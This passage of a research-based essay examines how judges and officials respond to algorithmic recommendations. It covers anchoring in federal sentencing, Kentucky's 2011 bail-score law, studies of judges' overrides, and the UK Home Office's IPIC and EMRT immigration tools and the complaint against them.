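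If reviewers behave the same way, showing them a second, competing recommendation could bring the average decision closer to the right answer while leaving individual decisions too high or too low. Claimants with identical cases would get different results depending on which number their reviewer had anchored on, and a manager who looked only at the average would wrongly think the problem was solved.

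### Judge Bennett's argument

Mark Bennett, a federal trial judge in Iowa, applied this research to the sentencing guidelines in *Confronting Cognitive "Anchoring Effect" and "Blind Spot" Biases in Federal Sentencing* (2014). He argues that the guideline range is a powerful anchor and that this is the main reason average sentences changed so little after *Booker*. *Booker* gave judges back much of their discretion, but they still saw the range before choosing a sentence.

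The argument is plausible, but the history can't confirm it, because average sentences would also have stayed much the same if judges disliked writing reasons or thought most of the ranges were about right.

Bennett's suggested remedy is for judges to study the general factors in the sentencing statute, such as the defendant's history and the need for deterrence, before they read the guideline calculation. The presentence report contains information on both. As Rachlinski and colleagues describe the procedure, the judge would settle on a tentative sentence before consulting the guidelines. An agency could do the same with an AI system by recording the reviewer's own judgment before showing the recommendation.

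This would add little work and fits both main accounts of anchoring. A judge who already has a number in mind doesn't have to start from the guideline range, and has gone through the facts without looking for ones that fit that range. Under *Gall*, judges should begin by calculating the range, but the change needn't conflict with that rule if the judge reads the general factors first in private and follows the official order at the hearing.

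Reading the range last won't hide it completely, though, because experienced judges can often guess it from the charge and the defendant's record. Judges who don't look at the range will also still have seen other numbers, such as the prosecutor's request, the statutory minimum or the sentence they gave in the previous case. To counter these arbitrary anchors, Rachlinski and colleagues recommend exposing judges to meaningful ones, and suggest that fairly tight guidelines may be the only reliable solution. They and Bennett agree that ranges anchor judges but disagree about whether to use the effect or avoid it. Using it makes sense if the recommendation is usually better than whatever number would replace it.

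### When moving towards the recommendation is reasonable

A judge who moves towards a guideline isn't necessarily making a mistake. Unlike a dice roll, a guideline can reflect thousands of earlier cases and a commission's view of how serious each offence is. Suppose a judge would have chosen 36 months, sees a recommendation of 56, and considers the guideline about as reliable as their own judgment. Choosing the midpoint, 46, would be sensible, but a researcher would observe the same movement if the judge were anchored.

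The guidelines also have legal weight. Federal law directs judges to avoid unwarranted differences between similar defendants, which they can hardly do without knowing what sentences others receive. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court said the system's procedures were intended to make the guidelines the "lodestone" of sentencing. So some of the pull that Bennett complains about is intentional.

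Many of the anchors in the experiments were informative too. Rachlinski and colleagues concede that the motion about the $75,000 minimum could have suggested that the defendant thought the case was worth little. The reminder about the Canadian cap raised the median award from $45,000 to $100,000 when it came from the defendant, but only from $55,000 to $60,000 when it was not attributed to anyone. Judges may have reasoned that a defendant who mentions the cap must fear a large award.

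But information can't be the whole explanation, because relevant numbers don't seem to influence people much more than irrelevant ones. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, Bystranowski and colleagues found an effect of 0.59 for relevant anchors and 0.52 for irrelevant ones. This comparison is rough, because the "irrelevant" group includes informative numbers that judges are legally required to ignore, such as a plaintiff's settlement offer. The dice are a cleaner test, and they also produced an anchoring effect.

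There is also evidence from real sentences in a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, cited by Rachlinski and colleagues. It examined Maryland cases in which the judge saw the wrong recommendation because of a mistake on the guidelines worksheet, and found that the mistakes influenced the sentences. The mistakes carried no information about the defendant, so the judges can't have been responding to better information about the case. They may well have been following what they took to be the official guideline, which is reasonable. Reluctance to write reasons is a less likely explanation, since Maryland's judges usually gave none.

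The Maryland result is worrying for anyone responsible for making sure reviewers catch errors, because defendants received the wrong sentence whether or not the judges behaved reasonably. But the remedy depends on why reviewers follow a recommendation. Reviewers who trust it because it is usually right need to know when it is likely to be wrong, while reviewers who would be influenced even by a roll of dice need to form a view before they see the recommendation.

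### An experiment to separate the two effects

To find out how much of the agreement with a recommendation comes from anchoring and how much from the duty to give reasons, researchers could vary both at once. They would give the same case files to four randomly chosen groups of reviewers. Two groups would see a recommendation and two would not. Within each pair, one group would have to explain any disagreement with the recommendation and the other would not. With a recommendation of 56 months, the average sentences might look like this (the figures are invented):

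| | No reasons required | Reasons required for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 36 months | 36 months |
| Recommendation shown | 46 months | 51 months |

In this example, seeing the recommendation adds ten months even when reviewers have no duty to explain, and the duty adds another five. An agency with these results would gain more from changing when reviewers see the number than from removing the duty.

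The top right group is awkward, because people can't knowingly disagree with a recommendation they haven't seen. Researchers could tell this group in advance that they will have to explain their sentence if it differs from a recommendation on file. This would show whether expecting to give reasons changes people's decisions by itself, for instance by making them read more carefully.

The basic design needs two additions. The first is to set the recommendations at random, too high in some files and too low in others, so that they contain no information about the case. Participants might still trust them, as the Maryland judges presumably did, but researchers could measure how often each group rejected a clearly wrong recommendation. The second is to ask participants afterwards, in confidence, what sentence they really thought was right. Someone who accepted 56 months to avoid writing reasons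 would probably give a lower figure, while someone who was anchored would give one close to 56.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2009), in *The Hidden Judiciary*, ran an experiment that resembles part of this design. They asked administrative law judges, who decide cases within government agencies, to compensate a woman for the distress of a discriminatory dismissal. She mentioned a similar case from a television court show, and half of the judges also heard that the award in that case was $415,300. The median award was $6,250 among judges who didn't hear the figure and $50,000 among those who did. Asking judges to explain their decisions did not weaken the anchor's effect.

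That result is evidence against the idea that writing reasons cures anchoring. Guthrie and colleagues had suggested written explanations as a remedy two years earlier, in *Blinking on the Bench*. The 2015 article still says that having to explain a decision reduces anchoring, but it cites a study of a different bias, which accountability made worse.

However, the 2009 experiment leaves the main question open. The judges apparently had to explain whatever they awarded, so it tested something closer to a two-sided duty. The figure from the television show was also not a recommendation, so nobody could save effort by agreeing with it. In *Think Before You Accept*, the experiment on AI writing suggestions, students who had to justify their choices did accept fewer flawed suggestions. Explaining may have helped there and not in the 2009 experiment because people can find the mistake in a flawed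 sentence if they look, while an award for distress has no correct answer to check against.

An agency that already keeps records can check for the duty's effect more easily than by running an experiment. If a range starts at 46 months and only sentences outside it need reasons, the duty should produce a cluster of sentences at 46 and a shortage at 44 and 45, because some judges who favour 45 will add a month to avoid the explanation. Anchoring should draw sentences towards the range more gradually. A cluster wouldn't prove that the duty is responsible, since judges may anchor on the bottom of the range or stay inside it to be safer on appeal. But if the number of sentences changed smoothly across the boundary, the duty would probably be having little effect on close cases.

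### Why the two effects could compound

Anchoring could strengthen the effect of a duty to give reasons, because a reviewer who has moved towards the recommendation has less disagreement left to explain.

Suppose a reviewer would have chosen 36 months without a recommendation, now sees one of 56, and thinks writing reasons is worthwhile only for a disagreement of more than a year. If the recommendation doesn't influence the reviewer's own view, the disagreement is 20 months, so the reviewer writes the explanation and imposes 36. If the recommendation raises the reviewer's own view to 46, the reviewer imposes 46 when there is no duty to give reasons. With the duty, the reviewer accepts 56, because a ten-month disagreement isn't worth explaining. The duty therefore adds ten months, but only if the reviewer is anchored.

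Selective recall would make this worse. In a fourth experiment, Englich and colleagues found that participants thought of arguments for a harsh sentence more readily after considering a high number than after a low one. A reviewer who has seen a high recommendation is less likely to suspect that it is wrong, which lowers *p* in the earlier model, and would also find it harder to write down why, which raises *c*.

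The duty could also reduce anchoring. Reviewers who know they may have to defend an override might search the file for arguments against the recommendation, as the experiment on used-car prices suggests they should. But if only overrides need reasons, reviewers have little reason to search, because they can agree instead. Requiring them to justify acceptance as well might not help if they just list the facts that fit the number. Asking reviewers for the best argument against the recommendation before they can accept it would address selective recall more directly.

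Researchers could test whether the duty and the anchor reinforce each other by having some reviewers write down their own figure before they see the recommendation, which should weaken the anchor. All reviewers would then have the same duty to explain an override. If the duty makes a smaller share of reviewers give in among those who wrote down a figure first than among the others, the two effects reinforce each other. The agency could then get more honest disagreement from its reviewers while keeping the duty to explain it.

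## Checking whether the pattern holds when an algorithm advises bail judges

Bail judges resemble the benefits caseworker more than sentencing judges do. They decide in minutes, often with an algorithm's advice, and researchers can later check some of their decisions against what defendants did. In Kentucky, judges became more lenient when the state attached a recommendation to a risk score they already used, though rejecting it took only a few words. They probably did so more to avoid blame than to avoid effort. They still rejected the recommendation in more than half of cases. It is less clear whether such overrides are worth protecting, because in the one city where researchers have measured their quality, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

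### Kentucky's score and the 2011 law

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge then took a few minutes to choose between releasing the defendant without payment and setting money bail, a sum the defendant had to post to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not pay bail of $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

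From March 2011 to June 2013, the officer worked out a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. A defendant with a settled address but no verified income (1 point), a pending case (7), past misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would score 12, which is moderate. A past failure to appear in court would add 2 points and raise the level to high. The judge heard the level but not the score.

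In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and recommended nothing for high-risk ones. Under *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), in the Kentucky Revised Statutes, the court "shall order" a low-risk defendant released. It must do the same for a moderate-risk defendant, but also consider conditions such as electronic monitoring. However, the section refers to a defendant who "poses low risk", not one with a low score, so a judge who distrusted the score could disagree with it.

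A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but Albright reports that saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough. The section required a written order with reasons only when a judge refused to release someone under a separate scheme, which credited defendants $100 towards their bail for each day in jail. A 2015 bill in the Kentucky legislature proposed written findings with "reasons specific to the defendant", but as of 2025, the written order in the Kentucky Revised Statutes still applied only to the credit scheme.

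Kentucky therefore had about the weakest form of a rule requiring judges to explain only their overrides. If the recommendation changed decisions there, the effort of explaining an override can't have been the main cause.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Agencies usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so nobody can tell which one changed decisions. Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk levels before June 2011, and the way they were calculated stayed the same. This let Albright isolate the effect of the recommendation, using data on about 131,000 initial bail decisions.

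A simple comparison uses high-risk defendants as the control group, because the law made no recommendation for them. Judges treated them much the same before and after the change. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%.

The more careful comparison is between defendants just on either side of a cut-off. Defendants who scored 13 and 14 were nearly equally risky, but after June 2011 only those who scored 13 were recommended for release. The table gives the estimated difference in rates of release without money bail at each cut-off, in percentage points.

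| | Moderate versus high risk (13 and 14) | Low versus moderate risk (5 and 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| After the law | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Change | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The 6.5-point gap before the law came from the "high risk" label and from a jump in felony convictions at a score of 14. Both remained afterwards, so the additional 6.2 points should be the effect of the recommendation.

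The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to levels they hadn't heard before. The boundary between low and moderate risk can be used to check this, because the level changes there but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in judges' decisions at that boundary was about 80% as large before the law as after it, which implies that judges already used the levels in about 80% of cases. The remaining 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points.

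That leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or about five or six more lenient decisions per hundred marginal cases. Among defendants with a score of 14, judges released only 16% without money bail, so Albright describes the effect as a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for marginal cases.

Another check is to look at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had a risk score of zero. A judge learns nothing from hearing that someone with no record and a minor charge is low risk. Yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%, so the recommendation must have influenced judges in some way other than by informing them about risk.

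The main weakness is that the data cover less than three months before the law, so the "before" estimates are imprecise. The law also ran to about 150 pages. Albright left out offences for which police now had to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, but other provisions may have affected the results. For example, the new credit for time in jail would cover bail of $500 after five days, so some judges may have stopped setting small amounts.

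### Blame or effort

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A mistaken release is more visible than a needless detention, but when the legislature has recommended release, it takes some of the blame if the release goes wrong. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In the earlier threshold formula, lower liability would make *L* smaller for mistakes that follow the recommendation.

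The effort of giving a reason would produce a similar pattern, though. From June 2011, judges had to give a reason for setting money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases but not in high-risk ones. Albright's design can separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, but not from that of the duty to explain, because the recommendation and the duty began on the same day and applied to the same cases.

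Effort is still the weaker explanation, because the judge was already on the phone and "flight risk" takes about a second to say. In the earlier model, even ten seconds of writing hardly changed the threshold unless the reviewer cared very little about the outcome.

Judges may also find a reason embarrassing to give, even a short one, such as calling someone with no record a flight risk. Before the law, they made harsh decisions in 40% of cases at a score of zero and 82% at a score of 13. These rates then fell by about 15 and 10 percentage points, respectively. So judges dropped over a third of their harsh decisions where these were hardest to defend, but only about an eighth where they were easiest to defend. A rule that filters out weak overrides should have roughly this effect. But the pattern doesn't show that embarrassment was the cause, since judges who feared blame would also have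 dropped harsh decisions first where they saw little risk.

Some judges may have been obeying the statute, which used the mandatory word "shall". In another version of the abstract, Albright refers more broadly to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", and that cost could include blame, embarrassment and the discomfort of ignoring the legislature.

Elections provide a partial test because they change how much blame a judge risks without changing the duty to explain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Compliance returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. So fear of blame can increase agreement with an algorithm without noticeably improving decisions.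 But the result doesn't prove that judges were using the algorithm to shield themselves from blame, since a judge who wanted to look tough before an election would also have detained more people. A stronger test would be whether judges also follow recommendations to *release* more often at election time.

### Most recommendations still failed to persuade

After the law, Kentucky judges released about 46% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail (the original 31% plus 15 points) and rejected the recommendation for the other 54%. *Roadblock to Reform*, an American Constitution Society brief by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, reports a higher override rate for the median judge, about two-thirds.

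The reform changed bail decisions more than it changed the number of people in jail. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. By the brief's calculation, it would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Release without money bail rose by 15 points, but many of the defendants newly excused from paying would probably have found the money anyway. Stevenson, who published the first study of the reform in 2018, found that the change in bail-setting faded as judges returned to their old habits. Judges still had to give reasons, so perhaps they got used to giving them.

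Judges could have overridden the algorithm this often without thinking its scores were wrong. A recommendation combines a prediction about the defendant with a policy on how much risk to accept, and a judge can agree with the prediction but reject the policy. According to Albright, a cut-off that matched the judges' existing leniency would have recommended release only for scores below 4, but the state set the cut-off at 14. A judge who set money bail for everyone with a score of 4 or more would have ranked defendants as the algorithm did and still overridden its recommendations in a large share of cases.

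The override rate would also jump if a benefits office set its AI system to approve far more claims than caseworkers were used to approving. Managers might then wrongly conclude that the caseworkers distrusted the system's accuracy. Virginia's sentencing guidelines were the opposite case, since many of their ranges were based on what judges were already doing.

Virginia also gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018) summarises the evidence from both states, where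 the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants but incarceration rates hardly changed.

Some judges follow the algorithm's recommendations most of the time and others only rarely (American Constitution Society, 2018), so national averages would hide a lot of variation. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, reports that a federal judge found that local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. That finding formed part of a successful constitutional challenge to the county's cash-bail system, in which individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

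So requiring a token explanation for overriding a recommendation doesn't necessarily make judges defer to it. In Kentucky, the recommendation changed some decisions but left most of the judges' disagreement intact. The state later took judges out of the decision for some defendants, through a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the change in rearrests was small and not statistically significant.

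### New Jersey's written explanation

New Jersey's rule is more demanding than Kentucky's. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2020), a court that goes against a risk assessment's recommendation on how to release a defendant, or on what conditions, "shall provide an explanation" in the document that authorises the release. This provision does not require an explanation when the court follows the recommendation.

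The duty requires a judge to explain release conditions that are stricter or more lenient than recommended, but it sets no standard for the explanation. A single phrase might be enough, as in Kentucky, although it would at least be in writing, so a lawyer could quote it.

The explanation goes in a release document, which a judge doesn't issue when keeping the defendant in jail. Detention has its own procedure, in which the prosecution files a motion and can appeal if the judge denies it. In *State v. C.W.*, a 2017 case published by the New Jersey Courts, prosecutors appealed such a denial. The appeal court had to decide how closely to review these decisions and how much weight to give a juvenile record, which the risk scores don't count.

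An override based on a juvenile record is easy to explain because the judge can name a relevant fact that the algorithm left out. Judging by the sentencing evidence, the possibility of an appeal probably matters more than having to write down the reasons. The burden also falls more heavily on judges who release someone against the algorithm's advice. They may have to write an explanation, defend it against the prosecution's appeal and take the blame for any later crime.

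There seem to be no published figures on how often New Jersey judges go against the recommendations, or on what they write when they do. Even with such figures, the effect of the duty to give reasons would be hard to measure. The whole Act took effect on 1 January 2017, so, as with the PROTECT Act, comparing decisions before and after that date would not separate the effect of the duty from the effects of the new detention procedure and everything else that changed.

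### Why the quality of overrides is hard to measure

In bail cases, unlike in sentencing, the law gives judges a fairly clear, measurable aim, which is to release most people while limiting missed court dates and new crimes. Researchers should therefore be able to check whether judges' overrides are good decisions. But they can observe misconduct only among the people judges release. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because only the cases selected for release are labeled "misconduct" or "no misconduct".

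Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 miss court or commit a crime. An algorithm would also have released 80: 70 of the same people, eight of whom misbehaved, and ten people the judge jailed. Nobody knows how those ten would have behaved. The algorithm's total could have been anywhere from eight, if all ten had stayed out of trouble, to 18, if none had, compared with the judge's 12.

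This uncertainty is also large in real data. Angelova and colleagues assumed first the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Similarly, a benefits office may discover that a claim it paid was fraudulent, but it seldom learns that a claim it refused was honest unless the claimant appeals. If it checks only the outcomes it sees, it will find the mistakes of lenient reviewers but miss those of harsh ones.

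Angelova and colleagues got round the problem because the courts they studied assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge saw similar defendants, but some judges released many more of them than others. The method works in three steps:

1. Take all defendants below a certain risk score. Suppose one judge releases 80% of them and 13% of those released misbehave, while a more lenient judge releases 90% and 14% misbehave. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone in the group would see 15% misbehave. That is the misconduct rate the algorithm would have if it released everyone below that score.
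2. Repeat this for many different cut-offs, to find the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The last step separates disagreement about how many defendants to release from disagreement about which ones, which the Kentucky figures mix together. If a judge is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order, the two will have the same misconduct rate when compared at the same release rate. The judge can do better or worse than the algorithm in this comparison only by choosing different people to release.

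The method depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. If the people even those judges jail are far more dangerous than the trend suggests, the algorithm will look better than it is. The results were similar with several ways of drawing the trend, and with a more cautious version that extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest.

### What the overrides were worth

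Angelova and colleagues studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region that began giving judges risk scores in the mid-2000s. Their data come from the version of the tool used from 2016 to early 2020. The tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crimes, and converted them into a recommendation. It recommended release in about 84% of cases, usually with regular check-ins.

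Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, without increasing the number of people released. But 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so whether human review helped depended on the judge.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar points on the risk scale and for similar-looking defendants. They also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court administrator who saw only override rates could not have identified the 10% of judges whose overrides were worth heeding.

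The difference seems to lie in how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers built a second algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the data available to the first. The better judges outperformed this second algorithm, which suggests that the additional information they used was helpful. The weaker judges did worse than the second algorithm, so the additional information mostly made their decisions worse.

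The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also overreacted when a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, jailing more people who looked low-risk with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. In a survey, they placed far more importance than the better judges on demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, and less on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

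Pretrial officers in the same city could also recommend overriding the algorithm in specific situations, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention, so needing approval didn't stop them from being harsher than the algorithm. Perhaps supervisors, too, worried more about a release that went wrong than about a needless detention.

These results come from one city and measure the accuracy of decisions only by defendants' misconduct. A judge who jailed fewer parents of young children, for example, might look less accurate for pursuing a goal many people would support. The law there forbids judges from pursuing such goals at the bail stage, and the results held across groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. The same comparison would be less fair to reviewers in jobs where they may properly weigh several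 goals.

Research in other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, and another that found no measurable justification for most of doctors' departures from a heart-treatment guideline. But a third study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, possibly because doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit.

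### Which overrides a duty would remove

Discouraging overrides does harm only when the overrides it prevents would have been better than the algorithm's recommendations. In this city, most overrides were no better. A requirement to give reasons that reduced every judge's overrides by the same proportion would probably have lowered misconduct, even though some of the best judges would also have overridden less often.

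But a duty to give reasons might affect some judges more than others. Suppose ten judges each make 100 overrides a year. Nine of them cause five extra cases of misconduct each, and the tenth prevents five, so the overrides cause 40 extra cases in total. If a new duty halves every judge's overrides at random, the override rate falls by 50% and the total falls to 20. If the duty leads only the tenth judge to stop overriding, the override rate falls by just 10%, but the total rises to 45.

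There is some reason to worry about the second case. A judge can write "out-of-state address" in a moment, and it sounds objective. Explaining that a defendant's drug problem is under control, and that counselling will do more than bail, takes a paragraph, and critics can attack it more easily. If the better judges rely on reasons of that kind, having to write them down may burden those judges more than their colleagues. No study has tested this in bail courts, and the requirement could instead burden the better judges less, since a good reason may be easier to write down than a hunch.

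A court could record judges' reasons for overrides and link them to outcomes to see whether overrides that cite an address have worse outcomes than those that cite treatment. If they do, it could train judges to ignore addresses, or require more explanation when they cite one, and leave overrides that cite treatment alone. The comparison would require random assignment of cases, or something close to it, because when a judge overrides the algorithm to jail a defendant, the court can't observe what the defendant would have done if released (the selective-labels problem).

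## Recognising a one-sided duty in public offices and insurers

New Jersey's duty to explain an override is in a public statute. In an office, a similar duty may exist only as a text box that opens when someone clicks "reject", which outsiders rarely see. One such box has come to light at the UK Home Office, in a tool for choosing which immigration cases to work on. Officials have to explain why they reject its recommendations but not why they accept them. Nobody outside the Home Office knows how much this one-sided duty changes officials' decisions, and the data protection regulator doesn't appear to have ruled on it.

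### How officials accept and reject recommendations

The tool's name is Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. The Home Office described it during a dispute over a freedom-of-information request, which Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had to settle. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), it works like this:

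1. A "business rule" searches the records for cases that meet certain conditions and recommends which immigration action an official should consider next.
2. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool lists the cases in order of priority.
3. A member of staff considers each recommendation and accepts it if the action is appropriate or rejects it if not.
4. After an acceptance, nothing happens until staff also enter the action in the main casework system.

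The unequal treatment is in the third step. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training materials for IPIC after a year of requesting documents. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They can change either decision, but they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

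The fourth step complicates the comparison, because once a recommendation is accepted, someone has to enter the action in another system and carry it out. An official who only wants to get through the list might find it quicker to write a sentence and reject the case. But if the office counts completed actions, a rejection takes time and adds nothing to the total. The Home Office told the ICO that it has no targets for acceptances or rejections, while Privacy International writes of "punishing targets and casework backlogs". Both could be right, because a target for completed actions isn't formally a target for acceptances.

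### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that the caseworker always makes the final decision, and that the department encourages staff to reject any recommendation they think inappropriate. The department also checks a random sample of the data behind its rules every year.

In the earlier model, encouraging rejections and setting no acceptance targets should both reduce *b*, the extra blame for a mistaken override. Neither reduces *c*, the effort of writing the explanation, or *k*, the effort of reading the file. The Home Office's assurances therefore don't address the complaint about the text box, though they would matter a great deal if the explanation took only a few seconds to write.

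In November 2024 the ICO accepted the Home Office's account, including its claim that it encourages staff to reject bad recommendations. But the ICO was ruling on whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, which it allowed, and not on whether officials review recommendations properly. It also relied on user guides, which are weak evidence of what staff do when they are busy, though good evidence of what the Home Office tells them.

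The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International found that the training materials refer to recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens can apply to stay in Britain. The Home Office replies that IPIC never recommends whether to grant an application or bail, only which case an official should take forward. Some of this disagreement may be about wording. A recommendation to consider someone for deportation moves that person up the queue, and a critic could fairly call it a recommendation about deportation.

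If IPIC is just a queue, a wrong acceptance mostly wastes an official's time, provided someone later looks at the case afresh. The Home Office says a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. It's less clear whether this is a second person or the same official copying an accepted recommendation into the main system. If it's the same official, the fourth step doesn't add another check.

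Privacy International calls IPIC an AI tool, but the Home Office says it is "not trained", meaning that it applies fixed conditions instead of learning patterns from data. This should make it easier for caseworkers to explain why they reject a recommendation. They could in principle point to the condition that was wrong, such as an outdated immigration status, which is rarely possible with a large language model. But they can do so only if the screen shows which conditions produced the recommendation. Outsiders can't fully check this because the Home Office redacted parts of the material on what caseworkers see.

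### The complaint and the regulator

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT). Its summary, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, argues that the required explanation and the unequal time limits are "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny and therefore breach the legal duty to process personal data fairly. *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* adds that human review may be so limited that some decisions legally count as solely automated. The group wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make them lawful.

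Privacy International is a campaigning organisation making a case against the Home Office, but its description of the text box is credible because it comes from the department's own manuals. It infers from the box's design that officials accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The summary gives no figure for how often officials reject one.

Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* describes only the filing of the complaint, despite its headline. The ICO did not appear to have published a decision by early December 2026. IPIC was apparently still in use that autumn, since Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, lists it among the AI tools that the immigration system is trialling or using.

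The ICO reprimanded the Home Office on 25 November 2026 over a border watch-list system called Helios, not over IPIC. The case is still relevant here because staff who found an error could do little about it. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a dedicated team had corrected mistakes in the old system in real time. After Helios replaced it in October 2024, users could no longer amend records and had to report errors to the owner of the original data. But the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to report them, and it told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

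In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to act on them. The Home Office later acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. A manager who saw few reports could have concluded that the data were accurate. Similarly, if an official has to search for the right form or email address before overriding a recommendation, a screenshot of the "reject" button won't show that extra work.

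### A tool that limits the available answers

The EMRT advises officials on whether migrants on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags or move to a "non-fitted device", which requires them to submit biometric information several times a day. Officials review each case every quarter. The tool also calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time before someone can stop wearing the ankle tag.

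According to Privacy International, officials can accept or reject the tool's recommendation but have no broader discretion. If the tool recommends the ankle tag and the official thinks the person needs no monitoring, rejecting the recommendation would typically lead to the non-fitted device. The log would then record an override, even though the official hadn't reached the outcome they thought right. Making the explanation optional wouldn't solve this, because the screen doesn't offer that outcome.

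Privacy International argues that the tool, through its harm score, in effect sets the length of tagging without a human decision. If so, nobody accepts or rejects a recommendation on length, and a duty to give reasons would have no effect there. An agency could report a healthy override rate for its recommendations while the score automatically decided the more important question of how long someone is tagged.

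Home Office figures cited by Computer Weekly show that officials used the EMRT in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. We cannot tell from this whether the reviews were rushed unless we also know how many officials shared the work. That many reviews would leave one person little time to think, but a team of ten would have only two or three each.

### Why a low override rate would settle little

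Suppose the Home Office announced tomorrow that officials reject 3% of IPIC's recommendations. Privacy International would probably call this rubber-stamping, and the Home Office could reply that the recommendations are good. Lack of time would explain it just as well. In the three invented offices below, reviewers override three recommendations in every 100:

| | Wrong recommendations per 100 | What reviewers do |
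|---|---|---|
| Office A | 3 | Read every file and reject all three |
| Office B | 15 | Notice 12 errors but take the trouble to explain only three |
| Office C | 15 | Have time to read only 20 files, and reject the three errors they find there |

Removing the text box would help office B, where reviewers might then correct nine more errors. It would do little in office C, which needs more staff or fewer cases. Office A needs no change. An outsider who knows only the override rate can't tell the three offices apart.

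In the Polish employment offices described earlier, some managers forbade overrides. An advisor under such a manager would make very few, whether or not the advisor had to give reasons. The Polish case therefore doesn't prove that having to give reasons causes deference, because the managers' bans would also have reduced overrides.

Comparing override rates between offices doesn't solve the problem either. Kentucky's bail judges overrode recommendations far more often than the Spanish police who used VioGén. But Kentucky's recommendations were much more lenient than its judges, while VioGén's assessments may have been close to what the police already thought.

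None of these offices had a comparison group of similar staff who used the same tool in the same months without the duty. The Home Office could easily create one by choosing half of its IPIC teams at random and making the explanation optional for them for a few months. If those teams rejected noticeably more recommendations than the others, the requirement to explain had been reducing rejections. To learn whether the additional rejections were right, the Home Office would also have to recheck a sample of the cases.

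### How to spot a one-sided duty

An outsider can find out whether a duty is one-sided from manuals, blank forms and screenshots, without any data on decisions. The files listed in Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* are a good guide to what to request. They include separate IPIC manuals for caseworkers and managers, training guides for several teams, and the forms that officials fill in after a tagging review. Separate forms cover keeping a person on the tag, someone suitable for the non-fitted device, and someone already on it. Comparing the first two forms would show whether one outcome requires more writing.

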